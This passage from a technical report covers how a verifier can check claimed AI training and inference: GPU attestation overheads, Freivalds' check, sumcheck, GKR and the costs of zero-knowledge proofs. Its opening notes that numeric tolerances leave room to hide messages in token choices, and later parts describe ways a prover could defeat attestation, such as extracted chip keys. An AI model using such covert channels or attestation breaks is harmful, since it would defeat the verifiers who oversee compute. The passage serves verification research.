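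Tolerances also leave a state room to hide messages in its choice of tokens. Exact replay would remove most of that room, but the verifier may then lose the compute savings from checking all the tokens at once, because a parallel pass can round differently from token-by-token generation. The verifier would then need software that produces identical bits both ways, or would have to regenerate the sampled answers token by token. For a 1% sample, regenerating the answers raises the compute overhead from about 0.3% to 1%.

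## What does it cost to have the hardware attest to the computation?

With attestation, the verifier checks a chip's signed statement instead of repeating the computation, so the arithmetic doesn't have to be reproducible. On a single well-configured GPU, this can reduce throughput by less than 1%, but the loss is larger when work is spread over many GPUs.

### From a secret key to a signed report

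A GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs a processor that runs a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the machine's owner never holds. Intel's version is called TDX. Nvidia added the GPU's part, which it calls confidential computing, with the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works:

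1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, unchangeable code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware (the chip's built-in software), which then checks the next piece.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It combines some of these measurements with its secret to make a second key, which signs a report of all the hashes.
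4. The verifier traces the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked them, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values.

The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine, so the verifier knows which software was controlling the GPU.

A hardware firewall keeps the machine's owner out of the GPU's own memory. That memory is unencrypted, because the GPU can only calculate with readable data, so calculation inside the chip runs at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300, a chip from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

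### Where the time goes

The processor and the GPU must exchange data through a shared buffer, encrypting it on one side and decrypting it on the other. On the B300, this cut the transfer rate from 55 GB to 11 GB a second. Commands to the GPU also take longer, by about 12 microseconds each on a B200, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each decoding step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

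Each command incurs the same delay, however much work it starts. If a step took 50 milliseconds, the same delay would add less than 5%. A large model on one GPU therefore slows down only slightly, since it does more work per command and its weights stay in the GPU's memory. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested H100s with one request at a time. Throughput fell by 6.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.6% for one with 14 billion, with no measurable loss at 70 billion. Larger batches also spread the delay over more work, and software can reduce the number of delays by bundling many commands into one.

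The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce because it grows with the amount of data. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, cut bandwidth by about 10% when several GPUs combined their results. Small messages took about four times as long.

The slowdown could be worse on the network between servers. GPUs normally send data straight to a network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. For a rough estimate, suppose the reference run spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. After every step, each chip would send about 12.7 GB of gradients and updated weights to chips holding other copies. At 10 GB a second, roughly the speed of the encrypted path, this would take 1.3 seconds, or about a fifth of a six-second step, though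 the delay would be smaller if the chips could keep calculating during the transfer. A newer standard would let the GPU and network card exchange data directly and securely, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the B200 system.

Start-up is slow mainly because the weights have to cross the encrypted path. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the usual software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential mode. If each of the reference run's 466 interruptions added 287 seconds to the restart, the total would be 37 hours, or 2.9% of the 54-day period. At 8.4 seconds, it would be about an hour. The slowdown is greater for a service that keeps swapping models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues found that an H100 swapping models had 45% to 70% higher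 throughput without confidential mode.

### Measured overheads for inference

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, both companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Two other groups have less at stake. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Anonym, part of Mozilla, reports losses of 15% and 17%.

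| Chips | Model | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion, mixture of experts | 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, 4-bit | 1 to 32 at once | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
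| 4 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, mixture of experts | 32 at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s, modified software | the same | 32 at once | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 128 at once | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B300, one setting changed | the same | 128 at once | 9% | Yin and Wang |

Software accounts for most of the spread in measured overhead. Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program and leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which restored the normal speed on one GPU. Yin and Wang turned off the overlap in both modes. This slows ordinary serving too, and confidential computing then reduced performance by only about 1%. Their B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences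 mean little.

On eight B200s, confidential mode had no measurable effect on performance with up to eight simultaneous requests, but reduced it by about 5% with 64 or more. The loss was largest for short answers, reaching 14% at 256 tokens, because processing the prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs and makes up more of the total work when the answer is short.

Faster chips can lose a larger percentage of their performance, because the calculation speeds up and the encrypted path doesn't. With the same software and workload, a slower Blackwell card lost about 10% and the B300 lost 26%.

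### Training on many GPUs

Asad and Grunseid also trained models on eight B200s in one server. Each step took 13% longer for a dense 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size. With 8-bit arithmetic, the dense model's steps took 24% longer. Encrypted traffic between GPUs caused all of the extra time. A 13% slowdown would add almost nine days and $13 million to the reference run. That is more than the single-digit slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers could accept, and the 13% figure leaves out the network between servers.

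The H100s in the reference run couldn't offer the same protection. On that generation, Nvidia assigns a whole group of GPUs to one customer and treats the links between them as private. This may be enough for someone renting a server, but a prover who owns the server can tamper with the links.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher overheads from an emulation. The researchers wrote their own encryption programs because Nvidia had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

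In data-parallel training, every GPU holds the whole model, and the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each combination requires every GPU to perform 4(n − 1) encryptions or decryptions. GPT-2-XL needed 142 combinations per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 of these operations per step. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. When two GPUs split the model instead, steps took 21% longer.

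The B200 measurements are a better guide to the overhead than the emulation, since they used Nvidia's own encryption. GPT-2-XL also processed only one text per GPU in each step, so there was little computation relative to the encryption. But the emulation shows why large clusters risk higher overhead, because the number of encrypted messages grows with the number of GPUs in the ring.

### Attesting to data, models and test results

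A report about firmware doesn't show which data went into a training run or which model came out. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds this information by hashing an operation's inputs and outputs inside the confidential virtual machine and including the hashes in the signed report.

Large datasets have to stay on disk, where the machine's owner could alter a record after the system had checked it. The system therefore hashes each record along with its position when the training program reads it. It multiplies the hashes together, so the final value is the same whatever order the program reads the records in.

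The tests used one H100. The baseline already ran in confidential mode, so these costs come on top of those above.

| Task | Without the extra hashes | With them | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, data in memory | 401.6 min | 401.7 min | 0.01% |
| Train GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Chat of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
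| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 3 times as long |
| Prepare a dataset on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Signing takes about a second. A single prompt is slow because the system first spends about 27 seconds hashing the model and other inputs, but a longer chat spreads that time over many answers. Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task, so it takes a smaller share of the total time when the model does more work per record. Using one processor core each, the 2,048 servers could hash the reference run's 1.9 billion sequences in under 40 minutes. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work.

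Attestation can also let an auditor test a developer's model when neither trusts the other. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, the developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave (a protected area like the confidential virtual machine), and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result with hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's weights or questions, and users can later check that they are talking to the audited model.

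The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processors without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was 48 times as expensive as the GPU, mostly because it had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guess that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the H100 measurements suggest it could be far lower. Audits are small jobs anyway, and a test of 10 million tokens would cost $580 at the prototype's price. Memory limits were a bigger problem, since the enclave could hold only a compressed 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 51% on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version.

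### What the low price buys

If the hardware is sound, attestation covers every step, so a prover can't hide a single forged step that random sampling could miss. But the verifier has to trust Nvidia's keys, its reference values and firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect. A government could defeat the scheme if it forced or tricked Nvidia into signing false values. Yin and Wang also found that attestation on the B300 doesn't cover the software that controls the switches between GPUs, and the machine's owner runs that software.

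Nvidia designed its protection for customers who distrust a cloud company, and it does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its wiring or memory, which would probably destroy the chip. A state could afford to destroy many chips, and one extracted key might be enough to sign false reports of work the chip never did. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the processor protections that GPU attestation depends on.

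The cost of repairing a break depends on what failed. A software update may be enough, after which the chips sign new reports. Shutting down the reference run's cluster for a day of updates and inspections would cost about $1.5 million. But if attackers can extract the identity keys, an update can't help, because nobody can rewrite a key burned into a chip.

At an assumed $30,000 per chip, replacing all 16,384 would cost about $490 million, nearly five times the cost of the run. But the run uses the chips for only 67 days, so it bears only part of that cost. If the chips would normally last five years, the run's share is $18 million. A break that forced replacement after four years would add $4.5 million to that share, or 4.5% of the cost of the run, and one after two and a half years would add $18 million. The owner could recover some of this by using the old chips for work that needs no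 verification.

A verifier could also combine attestation with other checks. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) simulates a service that accepts attested answers immediately, lets outsiders challenge them, and requires zero-knowledge proofs for up to 1% of queries. The simulation gives 99% of normal throughput and an added cost of $0.07 per query. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's assumptions, which include a 15% overhead for confidential mode and proofs that take over a thousand times as long as inference. At that rate, proving 1% of queries would take more than ten times as much computing as answering all of them. Regenerating 1% of the answers on a separate trusted cluster would add only about 1% to the computing, and could expose widespread cheating even if the prover had stolen the chips' keys.

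## Can a matrix multiplication be checked for less than it costs to compute?

A verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication or trusting the chip that did it. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, the width of the layers in Llama 3.1 405B, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer operations than the product. Matrix products make up nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, so most cryptographic proofs about large models build on checks of this kind.

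### Multiplying by a random vector

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest method in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where all three are n × n matrices. The verifier picks a list of n random numbers, the vector s, and tests whether

A(Bs) = Cs.

It multiplies B by s first and then multiplies A by the result, so it never has to multiply two matrices together.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With s = (1, 2), Bs is (17, 23), and both A(Bs) and Cs are (63, 143). If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cs becomes (63, 145), which no longer equals A(Bs), so the test detects the error. It would miss this error only if the second number drawn for s were zero.

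Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations, which is 8.8 × 10¹² for n = 16,384. Freivalds' check needs three matrix-vector products of 2n² operations each, or 1.6 × 10⁹ operations in total for the same n. The multiplication therefore takes n/3 times as many operations as the check, a ratio that grows with the size of the matrices.

If C is wrong, it passes the check with probability at most 1/|S|, where S is the set from which the verifier draws the numbers in s. To see why, let D be the difference between C and the true product. D has a nonzero entry d in some row, and the check passes only if that row multiplied by s gives zero. Once the verifier has drawn every number in s except the one that multiplies d, exactly one value of that last number makes the total zero. Repeating the check k times independently reduces the chance of missing an error to at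 most 1/|S|ᵏ.

This argument requires exact arithmetic in which division always works. Cryptographers therefore use whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, known as a finite field of size p. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a common choice, one check misses an error less than once in 2 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The prover must commit to C before it learns s, or it could construct a wrong C that passes.

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, because the verifier still has to read all three matrices. At the reference run's speed, an H100 would take about 22 milliseconds to multiply the two matrices. Reading all three from its memory, a total of 1.6 GB at 16 bits per number, takes about half a millisecond. The check is therefore roughly 45 times faster than the multiplication, although it uses about 5,500 times fewer operations.

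*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) was an early use of this check with neural networks. It was designed to run image classifiers in an Intel enclave, which was much slower than a GPU. The enclave therefore sends every matrix product to an untrusted GPU and checks the answer. It computes the non-linear functions itself, but these accounted for only about 1.5% of the work in one network, VGG16.

The weights W stay fixed during inference, so the enclave can calculate Ws once in advance for a secret vector s. When the GPU returns output y for input x, the enclave multiplies y by s and x by Ws, then compares the results. This takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output, and the enclave no longer needs to hold the weights. For VGG16, the data it had to keep fell from 550 MB to 36 MB.

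For VGG16, throughput was 20 times that of running the whole network in the enclave, but for MobileNet, which is designed to do little work per layer, it was only 3.6 times as high. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even the best result was less than half the GPU's speed. The soundness error for a 50-layer network was below one in 22 billion.

Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change at every step, so the enclave can't keep reusing Ws. They suggest very large batches, which would let the enclave use each new Ws to check many inputs.

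Frontier training already uses very large batches, but the amount of data is a bigger obstacle because Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see the inputs and outputs of every product. For one full-size step of the reference run, sending just the six tensors per layer discussed earlier would take six hours over a 100-gigabit line, while 164 H100s could repeat the whole step in about ten minutes.

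### Sumcheck, worked through

Sumcheck, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a calculation without seeing the intermediate results. The prover claims that a polynomial, added up over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables, gives a certain total. Take three variables and

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁²x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₃.

The true total over the eight combinations is 12. In each round, the prover leaves one variable open, adds up the results over all later variables, and sends the resulting polynomial. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. The verifier then replaces the open variable with a random number, called the challenge, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim.

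| Round | Prover's polynomial | Value at 0 + value at 1 | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₁² + 6x₁ + 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | x₁ = 5 | 82 |
| 2 | 52x₂ + 15 | 15 + 67 = 82 | x₂ = 3 | 171 |
| 3 | 21x₃ + 75 | 75 + 96 = 171 | x₃ = 2 | 117 |

Finally, the verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) directly. The result is 75 + 12 + 30 = 117, which matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts. A real protocol would do the same in a finite field and draw the challenges from the whole field.

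The method saves no work on a sum of eight terms. With 30 variables, however, the sum has about a billion terms, and the verifier needs only 30 short checks and one evaluation of g.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. The correct first polynomial adds up to 12, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x₁² + 7x₁ + 2. At the challenge x₁ = 5 this gives 87, but the correct value is 82. The prover therefore starts the second round with another false claim and has to send another incorrect polynomial. If its claim is still false at the end of the last round, the verifier detects this by evaluating g itself.

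The prover escapes only if a challenge happens to fall where the false polynomial and the true one agree. The difference between two distinct polynomials of degree d is itself a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it equals zero at no more than d points. In a field of size p, the chance of hitting one of them is at most d/p per round. Over v rounds, the total chance is at most

v × d / p.

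For the example above, with p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this is 6/p, or less than one in 10¹⁷.

### Writing a matrix product as a sum

In a matrix product C = AB, the entry in row i and column j is the sum of the products of A's entries in row i with the corresponding entries in column j of B. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) showed how to check all the entries of C with a single sumcheck.

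The first step is to turn each matrix into a polynomial. A list with two entries, 3 and 7, becomes f(x) = 3(1 − x) + 7x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1. It also has values elsewhere, such as 23 at x = 5. For a longer list, each binary digit of an entry's position becomes a variable. The resulting polynomial is called the multilinear extension. Changing one entry of the list changes the extension at almost every point, so checking a single random point can reveal the change.

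A row or column number up to 16,384 has 14 binary digits. If a, b and c are the extensions of A, B and C, then

c(i, j) = the sum of a(i, k) × b(k, j) over all 16,384 values of k.

This holds even when i and j are lists of random field numbers instead of real row and column positions. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover sends C.
2. The verifier picks random i and j and calculates c(i, j) from the C it received.
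3. The prover and verifier run 14 rounds of sumcheck on the sum over k, using the verifier's c(i, j) as the claimed total.
4. The verifier evaluates a and b once each at the final random point and multiplies the results.

A wrong C passes the random evaluation in step 2 with probability at most 28/p. The sumcheck adds at most another 28/p, since it has 14 rounds of degree 2. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the total chance of accepting a wrong C is at most about one in 4 × 10¹⁶. The prover sends three numbers in each round, so the proof, apart from C, is 42 numbers, or 336 bytes.

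The prover can compute C by any method, and the proof adds little work. Once i and j are fixed, the prover combines the rows of A into one list of n numbers and the columns of B into another, which takes on the order of n² operations. The sumcheck then runs on these two lists. Each round halves their length, so all the rounds together process about 2n positions.

In Thaler's tests on a single processor core, multiplying matrices 1,024 wide took 2.17 seconds, and producing the proof added 0.03 seconds, or 1.4%. At 2,048 wide, multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%. The percentage halves when the width n doubles, as expected if the extra work grows with n² and the multiplication with n³. The verifier took 2.89 seconds in the larger case, only about six times faster than multiplying, but this version was designed to use very little memory, and Thaler describes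 faster ones.

*zkGPT*, a paper by Qu, Sun and colleagues on a proof system for language models, puts the extra work in practice at about four field multiplications per matrix entry. For two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, that is 2.1 billion multiplications, or 0.05% of the number needed to compute the product. But a field multiplication takes much longer than a 16-bit one on an AI chip, so the overhead in time would be larger.

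Qu and colleagues made this step nearly ten times faster. They grouped calculations to halve the multiplications, skipped the zeros that pad a matrix to a power-of-two size, and looked up precomputed products, since converted model weights take only a small range of values. The remaining work is mostly one field addition per entry.

### Chaining the layers together

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the GKR protocol, which links sumchecks backwards from the output so that the verifier never sees the intermediate results.

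Suppose the last operation in a model multiplies a matrix of activations X by weights W to give the output Y. The verifier picks a random point and calculates the value of Y's extension there. Sumcheck reduces the claim about that value to a claim about one value of X's extension and one value of W's. X is the output of the previous layer, so that layer's sumcheck starts from the claim about X. This repeats back to the model's input, which the verifier already has.

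If two calculations use the same layer, the verifier ends up with claims about the layer's extension at two different points. The prover then sends a polynomial for the extension's values along the line through both points, and the verifier continues with one random point on that line.

For a chain of 100 multiplications of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, Freivalds' check would require the prover to send about 27 billion numbers. With linked sumchecks, the prover sends the final matrix and a few thousand other numbers.

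GKR can handle any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, but the general version is much slower than the special protocol for matrices. When Thaler treated a 512 × 512 product as a network of separate additions and multiplications, the prover took 37.85 seconds, which was about 25 times as long as ordinary multiplication but over 250 times faster than the previous implementation. The special protocol's low overhead therefore depends on the regular structure of matrix products. Non-linear functions lack that structure, so provers usually handle them with lookups, which show that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

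The verifier also needs one value of each weight matrix's extension. To calculate these values itself, it would have to read all 405 billion weights of the reference model, which the developer wants to keep secret. Instead, the prover commits to the weights in advance with a polynomial commitment. This lets the prover show that the extension has a certain value at a point the verifier chose, which a Merkle tree can't do because it only reveals individual entries. Xia and colleagues point out that this commitment work can take the prover longer than everything else.

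In the original GKR protocol, the weights enter with the model's input, and every layer must pass them along until they reach the layer that uses them. Qu and colleagues use a later variant that lets each layer read the weights directly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also combines sumcheck and lookups to prove whole answers from small language models.

The prover can also produce a proof without a live verifier through the Fiat–Shamir transform, which uses a hash of the prover's messages so far as each challenge. A cheating prover can then try different messages until one produces a challenge that lets a false result pass. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and degree 2, that takes about 10¹⁸ attempts. A well-funded state could make that many, so such proofs need challenges from a larger field.

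### Why rounding gets in the way

All these checks test whether two numbers are equal, but a language model rounds the result of nearly every operation. If C is a rounded version of AB, it doesn't exactly equal AB, so an honest prover fails the check. Chen, Cheon and colleagues (2019) give the example of 1.11 × 2.22 in *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation*. Older protocols can verify that the answer is 2.4642, but not that it rounds to 2.46.

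The verifier can't solve this by accepting answers that are close, because closeness has no useful meaning in a finite field. In the field of size 101, for example, doubling 51 gives 1, because 102 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. So 51 is one half in this field, although it is nowhere near 0 or 1.

Leaving out the rounding doesn't work either. A sum of 16,384 products of 8-bit numbers needs up to 30 bits. Multiplying the result by another matrix of 8-bit weights brings this to 52 bits, and a third matrix multiplication brings it to 74, which no longer fits in a field of size 2⁶¹ − 1. A model with 126 layers would need numbers thousands of bits long.

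Provers therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove each rounding step separately. For example, to prove that x divided by 256 rounds to q, the prover can supply q and a remainder t, then show that x = 256q + t and that t lies between −128 and 127. Chen and colleagues express rounding as additions and multiplications that GKR can check, while Qu and colleagues use lookups to check the range.

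Tramèr and Boneh converted image classifiers to whole numbers with a loss of less than 0.5% in accuracy, but they expected training to be harder to convert because the weights change so much in size. A proof about a whole-number version also doesn't show that a developer's 16-bit training run happened as declared. To show that, the proof has to reproduce every rounding step the chips performed, in the same order.

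Freivalds' check can also be run with ordinary numbers if the verifier accepts small differences. If honest rounding shifts each entry of C by about u, and s is a random list of 1s and −1s, then each entry of Cs combines 16,384 rounding errors. These partly cancel, typically leaving an error of about √16,384, or 128, times u. A prover could therefore change an entry in every row by dozens of times the normal rounding error, and the result would still look like honest rounding.

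### Sumcheck with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts sumcheck to rounded numbers. The prover claims that a sum is approximately H. The steps are the same as in ordinary sumcheck, but the verifier accepts a mismatch of up to δ in the first round and half as much in each round after that. The verifier will probably reject a claim that is wrong by more than a larger amount, Δ. The protocol gives no guarantee for errors between δ and Δ.

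The gap between δ and Δ has to be very large, because a cheating prover can shrink its error gradually. In ordinary sumcheck, a false claim stays false unless the challenge hits one of the few points where the prover's polynomial agrees with the correct one. With a tolerance, a challenge near one of those points also helps the prover. For example, if the prover's total is wrong by 1, it can send a polynomial that differs from the correct one by x. If the challenge is a random number between 0 and 1, the new error equals the challenge, so a challenge of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.3. After 30 rounds like this, the error would typically be about 10⁻¹³.

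Bitan and colleagues prove that for v rounds of degree d, the soundness error is at most

vd / |S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ / Δ)^(1/c).

The first term is the one from ordinary sumcheck, where |S| is the number of possible challenges. The second term comes from gradual cheating. The value of c is about 3d with real numbers and about 2d with complex numbers, so complex challenges, spaced evenly around a circle, give better protection.

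For the sum of a billion products (v = 30 and d = 2), Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times δ to catch a false claim half the time, so the prover and verifier need 111 extra bits of precision. With 227 extra bits, the soundness error falls below one in a billion. By the formula above, a sum of 16,384 products would need about 64 extra bits to catch a false claim half the time and 179 for a soundness error of one in a billion.

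An honest prover's errors also add up, so for it always to pass, δ must be at least on the order of d × 2ᵛ times the error of a single operation. For a billion products, that factor is about two billion.

The 16-bit formats used in training keep only 8 to 11 significant bits. If the verifier had to allow rounding errors of that size in the prover's messages, the guaranteed limit on the final error would be too large to be useful. The prover would have to redo the sum at much higher precision and show that the training result was close to the more precise one.

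This can still be better than using ordinary sumcheck on exact real numbers, which get longer in every round. For 30 rounds and a soundness error of one in a trillion, Bitan and colleagues' formulas give about 2,400 bits for the exact method and 170 for theirs, leaving out constant factors. Another approach, which converts the calculation to a large, randomly chosen finite field, needs about as many bits as their method, but the prover does more of its work at that precision. Bitan and colleagues also expect their method to run faster because it can use a chip's ordinary floating-point circuits.

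Gradual cheating is a bigger problem if hashes replace the live verifier, because the prover can then retry each round until it gets a favorable challenge. Even with the 227 extra bits, the bound on the chance of a favorable enough challenge in one round is about 15%, so a cheating prover might need only a handful of attempts per round. Bitan and colleagues describe an attack that comes close to this bound. Reducing the chance to one in a trillion per round would take about 2,460 bits. The protocol therefore suits an inspection with a live verifier much better than a proof that anyone can check later.

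So far, Bitan and colleagues have applied the protocol to one simple task, in which a data owner proves that the product of two long lists, stored at two hospitals, adds up to about zero. They have not built or timed a prover. Three further problems stand between this and 16-bit training:

- **Linking layers.** GKR relies on the fact that two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. The approximate version of this fails with many variables, because two polynomials can be very close almost everywhere and still differ greatly in a few places. A prover could hide a large error there.
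- **Commitments.** Nobody has yet identified a polynomial commitment that stays secure when the values are only approximate. Without one, the verifier has to read the weights itself.
- **Chosen errors.** Honest rounding errors partly cancel out, but a dishonest prover can push every error in the same direction. Someone would have to work out how far such errors could steer a model over a million training steps.

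## Why does a full proof cost far more than the computation it proves?

Matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic in a language model, but proving them takes only a small part of the prover's computation. Most of it goes to handling the numbers between the products. The prover has to convert them to a finite field, show that it rounded each one correctly, look up non-linear functions in tables, and commit to the results.

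General-purpose proof systems, which ignore the structure of a neural network, require even more computation. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a paper on a prover built around lookups, puts their overhead at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the plain computation. Provers designed for neural networks avoid much of this overhead by using sumcheck for the matrix products.

### Working in a finite field

AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems based on elliptic curves, such as zkLLM, use fields whose elements are about 256 bits long. A 32-bit processor has to split each element into eight pieces, so one multiplication takes up to 64 smaller ones, plus extra steps to bring the result back into the field. Xia and colleagues point out that GPU provers do this almost entirely on the chip's ordinary integer units. Until very recently, these provers did not use the tensor cores,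 the matrix units that do most AI work.

Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, whose elements fit in one machine word. But ordinary results can then grow too large for the field and wrap around, which a dishonest prover can exploit. Suppose the prover must show, in a field of size 101, that 20 divided by 8 is 2 with a remainder of 4. The equation 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 holds, but so does 8 × 15 + 1 = 20, because 121 and 20 are the same number in this field. The prover must also show that the quotient is small enough so the result doesn't wrap around.

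*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover whose 31-bit field limits every intermediate result in this way. Most roundings need two range checks, one for the remainder and one for the quotient.

### Looking up the answers

Provers handle exponentials and similar functions with lookups in a table of correct input-output pairs. Range checks work the same way, with a table of allowed numbers.

To show that every pair it used is in the table, the prover first combines each pair into a single number with a random challenge. Suppose the table then contains 2, 5 and 9, and the model used 5, 5 and 9. For any X,

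1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 9) = 0/(X + 2) + 2/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 9).

The numerators on the right count how often the model used each entry. If the model had used a 6, the left side would include 1/(X + 6), which no choice of counts could match. The prover commits to its values and counts, the verifier picks a random X, and the prover shows that the two sums are equal. The work grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

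A wrong value used exactly p times would cancel out in a field of size p, because p equals zero in that field. A proof in Sable for 16,384 tokens makes over 300 times as many lookups as its field has elements, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion each.

A lookup table for a 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, and one for a 32-bit input needs over four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the common remedy of splitting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Softmax turns a row of attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so each weight depends on every score in the row, and no table could list all the combinations.

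*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) shifts each row of scores by a constant that makes their exponentials add up to 1, and the proof checks the total. It also splits each score into digits that can be looked up separately, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. With three 8-bit digits, three tables of 256 rows replace one of 16.8 million, but each score then takes three lookups and two multiplications instead of one lookup. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves claims about trained models, recombining the digits produces the highest-degree polynomial in the protocol, and a higher degree adds computation to each round of sumcheck.

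Other provers make different trade-offs between table size and the work per exponential. *NanoZK* (2026) stores the exponential at 1,024 points and interpolates between them. In six tests, this changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01%. Solberg's table has 8.4 million exponentials, so each attention score needs only one lookup.

### Committing to the witness

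The witness includes every activation and rounded value, a record of which table entries the model used and, in training, every gradient. Xia and colleagues report that for one light fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates a total of about 2.9 TB of GPU memory. It can run on an 80 GB chip only because it handles one layer at a time.

After committing to the witness, the prover needs the same values again to answer the verifier's challenges, so it must either store or recompute them. Sable computes each layer's witness three times, once to commit to it, once to prove the layer, and once to answer the final queries.

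Proof systems commit to data in two main ways. Hash-based systems expand the data with an error-correcting code, so that changing one number changes much of the encoded version, and then build a Merkle tree. Elliptic-curve systems multiply each number by a fixed point on the curve and add up the results, an operation called multi-scalar multiplication. Both have to process all the data. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to and prove a list of 268 million numbers, about 1.1 GB.

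Sumcheck ends with claims about values at random points. The prover must then show that these values match the commitments, a step called opening the commitments. The prover can reuse its commitment to the weights, but has to open it again for every proof.

The choice of commitment scheme affects proof size as well as proving and verification time. When Xia and colleagues switched one transformer block from elliptic-curve to hash-based commitments, proving time fell by about a third and verification time by about 60%, but the proof grew from under 1 MB to over 6 MB. The finite field also changed, so the commitment scheme alone may not explain these differences.

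### A count for one layer

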